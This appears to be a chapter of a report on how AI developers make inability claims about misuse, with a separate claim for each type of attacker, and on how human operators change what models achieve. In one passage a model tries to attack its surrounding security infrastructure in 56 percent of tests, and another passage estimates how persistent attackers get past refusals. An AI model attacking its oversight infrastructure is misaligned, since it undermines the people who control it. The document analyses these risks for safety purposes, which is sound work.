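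States don't always have to steal a model to use it. The group in the 2025 espionage campaign used Anthropic's ordinary product and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Developers can respond by limiting access. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic provides that model to vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was distillation, which means training another model on the first one's output. A state can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. Finding only one such case is mildly reassuring, but Fable had been available for less than three months of that period, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

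Governments can also restrict access to models. *Five Things*, a newsletter (mattsbiodefense, 2026), reported that on June 12 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order cuts off many harmless users, and a foreign agency might still get access through a front company or a citizen willing to help. It also doesn't restrict the developer's own government, which may be a customer. A safety case that relies on keeping states out should therefore specify which states.

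A developer that publishes its model's weights can't use this answer, because any government can download the model and fine-tune it on secret data without the developer knowing. Such a developer has to show that the model's uplift to states is small even after that training, or admit that its safety case doesn't cover them.

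## The view that each kind of attacker needs its own claim

A developer can make a separate claim about each kind of attacker. For example, it could claim that its model can't carry out an attack alone and adds almost nothing to what novices can do, but might help a skilled group considerably. Supporters of this view think a single verdict hides what people most need to know, because the same model creates different risks depending on who uses it.

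*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cyber campaigns from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organizations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. The other was the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. The model supplied skills that the criminal lacked, while the state-sponsored group used it mainly for labor. A trial with novices might have revealed the danger from the criminal but not from the state group.

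A model that gives everyone the same help can still increase the risk from some attackers much more than from others. Suppose an attack requires both know-how and materials, and a model raises anyone's chance of getting the know-how right from 10 to 50 percent. If a novice has a 1 percent chance of obtaining the materials, their chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. If a well-equipped laboratory has an 80 percent chance of obtaining them, its chance of success rises from 8 to 40 percent. Both chances rise fivefold, but the model adds 0.4 percentage points for the novice and 32 for the laboratory. Evaluators who measured only the model's know-how would see no difference between the two attackers.

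### What each attacker already has

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains these differences with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. The ladder is everything the attacker can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. States, criminal organizations and laboratories already have much of this, and a model can provide some of what they lack. The risk depends on what is still missing. For example, a model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges.

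A model may be able to carry out most steps of a cyberattack by itself, but a biological attack leaves more for the attacker to do. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and got 16 working viruses, or about one for every 19 designs tested. If designs succeed independently at that rate, a laboratory that can test 50 has about a 93 percent chance of getting at least one working virus, while someone who can test only one has about a 5 percent chance. The researchers also needed specially trained models and expert staff, so the result matters a great deal for a well-equipped laboratory but very little for a novice.

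For nuclear weapons, CSIS draws on Allison and Herzog to argue that AI may help states that already have scientists, industry or a civilian nuclear program.

The ladder is an analogy, and its chart comes from the author's analysis, not from measurements. The analogy can mislead because it suggests that each new rung brings the attacker closer to success. If the attacker can't get one essential item, such as fissile material, which is out of reach for nearly everyone, the other rungs may make no difference. A developer could then support a claim about novices mostly with evidence about that item, without a large trial.

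CSIS recommends that evaluators state the attacker's existing resources, the obstacle the model removes, and the human and physical obstacles that remain. These details would make the general form of an inability claim much easier to check. CSIS also wants evaluators to consider whether the same ability helps defenders. That matters for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't belong in an inability claim, because a model that helps defenders more than attackers can still help attackers.

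### How existing rules describe the attacker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already considers different attackers for different harms. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if a model reaches Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, High means that the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical means that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that it can complete the whole engineering process "without human intervention" when connected to the right equipment. For cyberattacks, a model can reach Critical in two ways, both of which depend on what it can do by itself.

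OpenAI also matches its testing to the attacker. Its evaluations should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model, and if OpenAI plans to publish the weights, they should add methods such as fine-tuning. This is a sensible rule for separate claims because it prevents a developer from testing for a well-funded group with the same modest effort it uses for a novice. But the rule works only if the threat model includes the well-funded group.

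Google's cyber threshold in January 2026, by contrast, was enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale", with no particular type of attacker, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This allows Google to count every attacker, but outsiders can't tell which ones it did count. In April, Google published a new version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which adds another kind of threshold called Tracked Capability Levels, according to a since-updated post by Google DeepMind (2025). The new version also merges the risks from misaligned models with those from automated AI research, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so the framework covers models acting alone as well as misuse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse separately, with its own threat modeling for weapons.

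Legal requirements have led OpenAI to cover both kinds of risk in one document. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models that make weapons or cyberattacks easier for malicious people, as well as "autonomous conduct that, if conducted by a human, would constitute a crime" such as murder or theft. This is OpenAI's account of how it meets its obligations, and other developers could meet them differently.

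The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has voluntary guidance on misuse. CSIS describes NIST's approach as measuring marginal risk against the tools an attacker already has. The table below compares these texts. The cyber thresholds for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are from the Frontier Model Forum's comparison and were current in January 2026.

| Text | Whose ability it concerns | Model alone, team or both |
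|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons, High | Novices making known threats | Team |
| OpenAI, weapons, Critical | Experts making new threats, or the model with no human help | Both |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Anyone for whom the model removes obstacles to larger operations, for example by automating them | Both |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model, with at most a general goal from a person | Model alone |
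| Google, cyber | Any attacker | Team |
| Amazon, cyber | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Team |
| Microsoft, cyber, Critical | A low-skilled attacker, or a well-resourced expert one | Team |
| Meta, cyber | The model for break-ins and new vulnerabilities, and no specified user for large-scale fraud | Mostly model alone |
| Frontier Model Forum, shared cyber thresholds | People with limited expertise, or fully automated attacks | Both |
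| OpenAI, framework for California and the EU | Malicious people, or the model itself | Both |
| NIST guidance, as CSIS describes it | An attacker who already has other tools | Team |

None of these thresholds explicitly mentions state programs, although Microsoft's "well-resourced and expert actor" could be one. Jackson and colleagues found that three developers, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, acknowledged cyber risk but had not specified any thresholds.

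OpenAI lost an inability claim with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. This result also undermined any inability claim about users who could delegate the work to the model.

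OpenAI then had to defend the release against two separate dangers, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, the new model refused 91.5 percent of requests for cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also created a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and the new model never did. Neither result can substitute for the other, because a model that refuses to help any criminal may still break out of a test, and vice versa.

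Refusals also protect against some attackers better than others. If every request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who gave up after one refusal would usually fail, but someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding. OpenAI has other safeguards, which 20 suspicious requests might trigger. Even so, a safety case based on refusals needs to specify how persistent and well-resourced the attacker is, just as an inability claim does.

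These thresholds may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### Weighing the claims against one another

Separate claims are more useful if a developer can compare them. One simple way is to multiply the number of attempts per year by the amount the model adds to each attempt's chance of success and by the severity of a successful attack. The figures in this table are invented, and a severity of 1 equals that of one successful attack by a novice.

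| Attacker | Attempts per year | Added chance of success | Severity | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Skilled groups | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| States | 1 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |

In this example, states account for most of the added harm even though the model helps each skilled group more. A developer that tested only novices would have examined one-sixteenth of that harm.

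Now suppose someone builds an autonomous agent around the model, and novices can delegate the whole attack to it. If this raises their added chance of success to 0.02, their share becomes 10 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.20, twice the states' share. The total more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.35, even if the agent helps no one else. A developer should therefore record which developments would change its conclusion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to document the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. These conditions are much the same as defeaters.

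The developer can also run the calculation backwards to decide how strong each claim has to be. Suppose it accepts a total of 0.09 and divides this equally among the three types of attacker. The model may then add at most 0.3 percentage points to each novice's chance of success, 3 points to each skilled group's and 0.6 points to each state's. If nobody succeeded without the model, about 1,000 novices would all have to fail with it to support the first limit with 95 percent confidence. The same would be true of about 100 skilled groups for the second limit and 500 state programs for the third. Nobody could run a trial with 500 state programs, and one with 100 skilled groups would be extremely expensive. The calculation therefore shows where a developer will have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

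This simple formula assumes that the model doesn't affect the number of attempts, which is often wrong. Suppose novices would make 10 attempts a year without the model, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. The model raises that chance to 0.2 percent, and because the attack now looks easier, novices make 30 attempts. Expected harm rises from 0.01 to 0.06, so the model has added 0.05. Multiplying the original 10 attempts by the added 0.1 percent gives only 0.01. The safer method is to estimate total harm with the model and subtract total harm without it:

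> Added harm = N₁ × P₁ × S₁ − N₀ × P₀ × S₀

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and S is the severity, with 1 marking the world with the model and 0 the world without it. This version also covers models that make each successful attack worse. The Frontier Model Forum treats as unresolved the related problem of how to define uplift that makes a whole population of novices more dangerous, as opposed to uplift that helps one attacker carry out a very large attack. The calculation puts both kinds of uplift on the same scale, although the inputs may be little more than guesses.

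### What published risk models do with attackers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* attempts this kind of calculation for nine cyberattack scenarios, each with its own attacker, target and method. The attackers come from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyist hackers to states' highest-priority operations. For each scenario, the modelers estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack, first without AI and then with it. Because they estimate attackers and attempts separately, they can distinguish a model that attracts new attackers from one that lets existing attackers work faster.

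These models use autonomous tests as evidence about human-AI teams. For one scenario, ransomware against a small company, the modelers asked cybersecurity experts how likely a particular attacker would be to complete each stage with an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, far less than a human trial, but the estimate of what the operator contributes depends entirely on expert opinion. The modelers also tested language models as cheaper substitutes for the experts. The language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but they gave more conservative figures for inputs such as the number of attackers and the damage, which are among the hardest to check.

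In the ransomware scenario, the hardest stages of the attack changed as the model improved. The experts expected attackers without AI to have more trouble gaining extra privileges on a computer than moving through the network, but they expected the opposite for attackers using the best models of late 2025. An inability claim based on failure at one hard stage can therefore become outdated even if the type of attacker stays the same.

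The method is less informative about state attackers. The modelers usually divide an attack into specific techniques where this improves the estimates, but they keep to broad stages when they don't know which techniques an attacker would use, which is common with states. They also assume that defenses stay the same while AI improves, so they probably overestimate the damage where defenders adopt AI quickly.

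Dividing an attack into stages can also compound errors. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a true 50 percent chance of success, and experts estimate 60 percent for each. The true chance of completing the attack is about 3 percent, but the estimate is about 8 percent, roughly two and a half times as high. One critic of the method suspected that experts would estimate more accurately if modelers described the AI model in detail and asked them directly about the yearly damage. The final number may be more accurate that way, but reviewers would have little to examine. With separate stages, someone who disagrees can identify the assumption that seems wrong, and a developer can test it.

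The history of nuclear safety somewhat supports the more detailed method. The first systematic study of US reactor risks, published in 1975, found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The study drew intense criticism, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident later began with minor events of this kind. However, engineers had far more experience with reactors than anyone has with AI-assisted attacks, and the cyber modelers have not yet compared their estimates with real incidents.

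Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which the nine cyber models also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that lead to it. It can combine test results with other evidence and update the estimate when new information arrives. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, partly so that developers can tell when an AI model is approaching one. They also object that company thresholds are usually not based on specific threat models. Separate claims would help with that, since each one has to specify an attacker.

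### What separate claims cost

Separate claims require much more testing. Three types of attacker and four types of harm (biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber) make 12 claims, and comparing users with and without the model for each would take 24 groups of participants. The expensive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues covered only part of one of these claims.

The chance of a statistical error also grows with the number of claims. If a developer supports each of 12 claims at 95 percent confidence, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 46 percent. Reducing this to 5 percent would take nearly twice as many participants in each trial, even if no participant succeeded.

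Evaluators can avoid some of this work by starting with autonomous runs. If the model completes the harmful task alone, the developer can skip the trials and spend the rest of its budget on safeguards. If the model fails, the developer still has to consider each type of user, but some claims, such as the one about novices and nuclear weapons, don't need a trial.

Estimates of how often people will attempt an attack are very uncertain, especially for attacks that have rarely or never happened. In the invented example, novices add 0.01 harm with 10 attempts a year, but would add 0.001 with 1 attempt or 0.10 with 100. The developer can partly avoid this problem by calculating how many attempts would change its conclusion. Novices would overtake skilled groups at 50 attempts a year and states at 100. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree that it is well below 50, which would be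 enough to rank novices last.

Some attackers don't fit any category. A novice may hire a freelancer for the hardest step, or several amateurs may include one trained biologist. OpenAI's thresholds for weapons also leave a gap between novices making known threats and experts making new ones. A model might greatly increase an expert's chance of making a known weapon without helping novices or producing anything new. The Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to covering this case in its lowest tier, for a model that provides "minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", yet these experts may gain the most from a model. Developers could reduce such gaps if they defined attackers by what they have and lack, and tested people near the boundaries as well as typical members of each category.

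The developer also has to base a release decision on all these claims. If it can identify its users, it can respond to each claim separately. OpenAI, for example, initially limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone access at once, so it has to consider all the risks together.

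Risks that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. If a developer allowed up to 0.12 units of added harm from each type of attacker, all three types in the table would pass, although their total is 0.16. The developer could also make a failing category pass by splitting it, without reducing the harm. For example, states with 0.20 units of added harm would exceed the limit, but wealthy states with 0.11 and poorer states with 0.09 would both meet it. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each category, and the total has to include an allowance for attackers who fit none of the categories.

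## Whether a human operator raises or lowers what the model achieves

To make a separate claim about each kind of attacker, a developer needs to know how well each would do with the model. Most of the readily available test scores come from models working alone, and adding a person might raise or lower those scores. People don't always choose the best strategy, so they may interrupt a run that was going well, reject a correct answer, or never find out that the model could have done the whole task. A team that always chose the best strategy would do at least as well as the model alone, because it could delegate the whole task to the model.

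A person may also rescue a run that would have failed, so neither test sets a limit on the other. A simple formula shows when an operator helps and when an operator gets in the way:

> Team's chance of success = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the model's chance of success alone, o is the chance that the operator spoils a run that would have succeeded, and r is the chance that the operator rescues one that would have failed. Suppose an operator spoils 20 percent of good runs and rescues 10 percent of bad ones. If the model alone succeeds 90 percent of the time, adding the operator lowers the success rate to 73 percent. If the model alone succeeds 5 percent of the time, the same operator raises the rate to 13.5 percent. This operator improves results for any model that succeeds less than a third of the time alone and worsens them for any model that succeeds more often.

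In practice r also depends on the model, since a very weak one leaves the operator with most of the work. The formula matters for inability claims because developers usually make them about models that have failed an autonomous test. In that case, a is close to zero, so the operator has almost no successes to spoil and the team's chance of success is roughly r. Evidence that people interfere with strong models therefore does little to support an inability claim. The developer needs evidence about how often people rescue a model that is stuck.

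### RAND's two cyber studies

RAND has run the same hacking challenges with people and with AI agents. The AI Security Institute commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each covering a whole operation. Half had access to 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and half had no AI.

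AI's effect on completing a full chain was mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. Groups of this size can easily miss a real effect. If each group had 40 novices and 20 percent succeeded without AI, a true gain of 18 points would reach significance only about four times in ten.

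Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seem to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. This kind of help could lead more people to attempt an attack, even if it barely changes each person's chance of finishing.

Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had solved all of the challenges. Each took under an hour, and together they cost less than $20. Participants in the first study had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts containing no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

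An inability claim based on the first study would thus have been out of date by the time RAND published it. But the two studies differ in at least four ways, and they can't show how much each difference mattered:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released in 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Software | Chatbots | An agent that runs commands itself |
| Refusals | Affected half of the participants with AI | Did not prevent any solution |
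| The person's role | Chose and carried out the steps | Gave the goal and restarted frozen processes |

Newer models probably explain part of the change, since models have made large gains between generations on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. Refusals may explain another part. Of the participants who encountered a refusal, 40 percent had to follow up at least three times. Comparing these participants with the rest wouldn't show how much refusals held them back, because those who got further into an attack may also have asked more questions that the models refused.

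To separate the other causes, RAND would need to run the 2025 models inside agent software and give the 2026 models to people as chatbots. If the 2025 models then solved the challenges, the chat interface or the people using it had limited them. If novices chatting with Opus 4.6 solved them, the better model was enough without agent software.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it on novices. The operators were researchers who knew each challenge had a solution and could recognize a frozen process. One model also built on another's earlier progress on a target, which saved time and money. And, as in the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, the targets didn't defend themselves.

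### People and agents with the same models

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking contest on a university campus where people and agents used the same models, so a difference in models can't explain a difference in their results. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. They also ran four autonomous agents with each of these models on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 of computing, while the contest lasted 24 hours.

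The comparison is imperfect because more than half of the competitors were outside the study and the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. Still, newer models can't be the reason an agent beat most of the teams. From the chat logs, people often seem to have limited what the model achieved. Most competitors had said they would work through problems with the assistant, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They then ran the commands the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1 percent of its suggestions. A person who does only this adds delay and mistakes to what the model would have done with direct access to the computer.

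Skill at using AI made a large difference. Experienced AI users succeeded in 62 percent of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27 percent for inexperienced users. Some people with little knowledge of hacking did well because they knew how to use a model. The weakest teams often asked for the full solution repeatedly in the same conversation, which worked only 13 percent of the time.

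The agent software also made a large difference. With Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four agents solved 12 challenges and the worst solved 3. The best agent also solved only 3 with the weaker Haiku 3.5. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result from a strong model by choosing poor software. The RAND pair could also reflect a difference in software almost as easily as a difference in models.

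The contest also provides an estimate of r, though from a small sample. After the best agent had failed five challenges, its developers retried them with a person watching and giving occasional hints. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and put the agent in first place. In one of these challenges, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that its environment couldn't display. A person with relevant experience told it to examine the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested a wider search, and the agent did the rest of the work itself.

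The helpers rescued the agent on two of five challenges, or 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 85 percent. The helpers were experts who had built the agent, and they already knew where it had failed. The agent also got another attempt, and it might have solved one of the challenges without hints. Even so, three short interventions turned a complete failure into a success, and a developer who counted only the autonomous run would have missed this.

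### The NeuroGrid contest

The results of NeuroGrid, a much larger contest held in November 2025, seem to favor teams with AI. Hack The Box, the training company that ran it, compared 958 human teams with 120 AI-assisted teams on 36 challenges over 72 hours. According to the company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, about 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human teams, and the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high.

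The size of the advantage depends on the calculation. The 3.2 figure is an average of the ratios for each challenge, so a hard challenge that very few human teams solved can raise it considerably. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27 and 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7. Multiplying these rates by the share of teams that solved anything gives a ratio of about 2.7 for all active teams. Much of the advantage therefore comes from human teams that solved nothing, some of which may hardly have tried.

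Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. People who took the trouble to connect an agent to the contest may have been more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, and this alone could produce a large gap. The gap shrank to 1.69 among the top 5 percent of teams, where differences in commitment are probably smaller. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human teams, which made it more likely that the best team overall would be human.

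Hack The Box sells training in working with AI, so it has an interest in concluding that companies need staff with that skill. Its briefing reports that, among all teams that solved challenges, AI teams were 43 percent faster than human teams, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower. The briefing also reports that AI teams in the top 5 percent were about four times as fast as human teams, but 5 percent of 120 teams is only six.

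The main problem for an inability claim is that no group of models competed alone in NeuroGrid, so the contest cannot show whether the operators raised or lowered their agents' scores. It is also unclear how much the people in the AI teams did. Hack The Box describes them as overseeing their agents, but *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper promoting one of the entrants, calls the contest a test of "autonomous hacking capabilities". NeuroGrid mostly compares agents with humans if people hardly intervened, but it compares human-AI teams with humans if they intervened often.

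### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices, who spent up to 13 hours on the longest computer-based biology tasks, and also tested models working alone. Accuracy was about 5 percent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 percent for novices with several 2025 models. This is a large gain, to about 3.4 times the accuracy. The paper reports it as 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison.

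Yet the models often did better without the novices, as these average scores show:

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model) |

Part of the gap may come from comparing novices with whichever model turned out to be best, since a novice doesn't know in advance which one to trust. About half of the novices who had models expressed uncertainty when the models' answers differed. But novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that many novices discarded correct answers from the models.

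The novices' one clear win, on Humanity's Last Exam, is less convincing than it looks because some participants found questions from the exam posted online. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason. The higher score may therefore come partly from what participants found online and owe little to the combination of person and model.

These were written and coding tasks, so the comparison doesn't extend to the wet-lab trials, where someone had to do the physical work.

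### What research on human-AI combinations has found

Researchers outside AI safety have studied the same question in medicine, writing and many other kinds of work. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes the result most useful for inability claims, which is that the combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but it beat both when the person was stronger. The formula predicts this pattern.

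Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most of the systems were classifiers, which sort cases into categories and don't hold a conversation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the work in October using only studies of generative AI. The update, in which AI agents do nearly all the searching and data extraction, covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The typical combination therefore outperformed about 70 percent of people working without AI but only about 36 percent of the stronger partner's results.

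Only 171 of the effect sizes include a score for the AI alone, so the second result is based on less than a tenth of the data. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage and included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Attackers might also benefit from dividing work this way, though the studies that did so may have differed in other ways.

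*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. Anyone writing a safety case from the doctors' scores alone would have concluded that the model added almost nothing.

But people can also improve on a model. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 39 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone was less accurate than the average person. People also did better on questions that the model couldn't answer alone.

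The conversation seems to matter. In a second set of experiments, people who received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and couldn't reply did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Asking follow-up questions gives people a chance to catch an error that they often accept when they receive only a verdict. The models are old, and a multiple-choice question is much easier to check than a plan for an attack, so the size of these gains may not carry over. But the study shows that a model's failure on a question is poor evidence that a person with the model will also fail.

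Riedl and Weidmann also found that at least 38 percent of the variation in people's skill at working with AI cannot be predicted from their skill at the task itself. This supports Anthropic's practice of pairing scientists with experts in language models.

### How people help an agent that is stuck

Longer work gives an operator more chances to change the outcome. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 runs in which agents had ten hours to improve a language model through further training. The agents were good at fixing bugs and adjusting settings, but only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts involved a new strategy. When a second AI system reviewed the work, the main agent adopted all 22 of its suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy.

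The researchers then let a person intervene. Advice before the start changed which strategy the agent got stuck on, but not whether it got stuck. A single instruction to switch strategies partway through worked much better. With the same remaining budget, it beat letting the agent continue on its own from the same point on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. Extra computing was a poor substitute, since about 14 million more tokens solved only one more problem on the hardest benchmark.

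This is a problem for developers who hope to account for human help by giving autonomous runs a larger token budget. More tokens help an agent that is making progress, as in the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, but an agent committed to the wrong approach may spend them all refining it. The experiment used Opus 4.6 because newer models gave less consistent results or trained on the test questions, so it doesn't show whether today's best models get stuck as often.

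People's reports of ordinary work also suggest that a human operator raises what the model achieves. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks they had done with AI agents. A person's intervention got the work moving again in 76 percent of cases, and the agent recovered by itself in 23 percent. People rarely took over the task. They usually supplied missing information or clarified what they wanted (35 percent), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (another 35 percent). A novice could often do the first, since it requires only knowing one's own goal, but the second is more likely to take expertise. However, participants may have misremembered what happened, and some agents might have recovered if people had waited longer.

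The gains can be very large when the person takes over the difficult part. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents on tasks in professional software and let people take control whenever they chose. On one set of moderately hard tasks, this raised a weak model's success rate from 6.7 to 66.7 percent. When the agents had to ask for help, the benefit was small because they seldom asked. The 66.7 percent includes the person's own work, so it is little evidence of what someone without the same skill would achieve with the model. But it is a reason not to treat 6.7 percent as the limit of what the model can contribute.

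Operators also spend time checking the model's work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* reports that checking whether stolen credentials worked slowed the state-sponsored espionage campaign of 2025. An autonomous test on a practice network avoids this delay because software confirms each success. Without automatic confirmation, an agent that can't tell its real findings from its false ones may need a competent operator to achieve anything useful.

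### Testing the person, the model and the team

The obvious remedy is to measure all three on the same tasks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend this design for studies of dangerous capabilities. One group of people works with ordinary tools such as web search, the model works alone, and a second group of people works with the model. The researchers then calculate two ratios:

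> Uplift ratio = team ÷ person alone
>
> Synergy ratio = team ÷ the better of person alone and model alone

If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the uplift ratio infinite, however many participants there were. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has made something newly possible and needs the closest scrutiny. Evaluators should therefore also report how many people succeeded.

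The uplift ratio can't measure what the operator contributed. Gupta and colleagues list a trial with ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Those ratios could have come from operators who greatly improved on the models' work or from operators who merely copied some of it. The synergy ratio distinguishes these cases. For the novices in the biology study, it is about 0.5 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 0.7 on LAB-Bench, which means they scored about 49 percent and 30 percent below the best model.

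A low synergy ratio doesn't support an inability claim. If the model succeeds 50 percent of the time alone and 25 percent of the time with a human, a real attacker can reach 50 percent by letting the model work alone. Attackers can learn this from one another, and products that make delegation easy will lead people who never thought about it to do the same. The developer should therefore claim inability only if both the model's score and the team's score fall below the danger threshold.

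The paper also recommends more demanding statistics than most published trials have used. Because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, evaluators should have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold gain. If they find no effect, they should test whether any effect lies within limits they set beforehand, rather than only report that the result was not statistically significant. Such trials need far fewer people when success is common. Detecting a rise from 10 to 50 percent takes about 30 people in each group, while detecting another fivefold rise, from 1 to 5 percent, takes about 470.

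A developer that can afford to test groups of human participants has no good reason not to test the model alone as well, since this adds very little to the cost. It should run the model both in the chat interface the participants use and in the best available agent software.

Evaluators could learn more by adding a fourth group, whose members receive the agent's finished attempt and may accept it, correct it or send it back with one instruction. If this group does better than people who start from an empty chat window, those people were losing points because they didn't know how to delegate. If it also does better than the agent alone, people are fixing failed runs, and the difference directly estimates their contribution. The comparison with the agent matters most for an inability claim, and it works best on tasks the agent has already failed.

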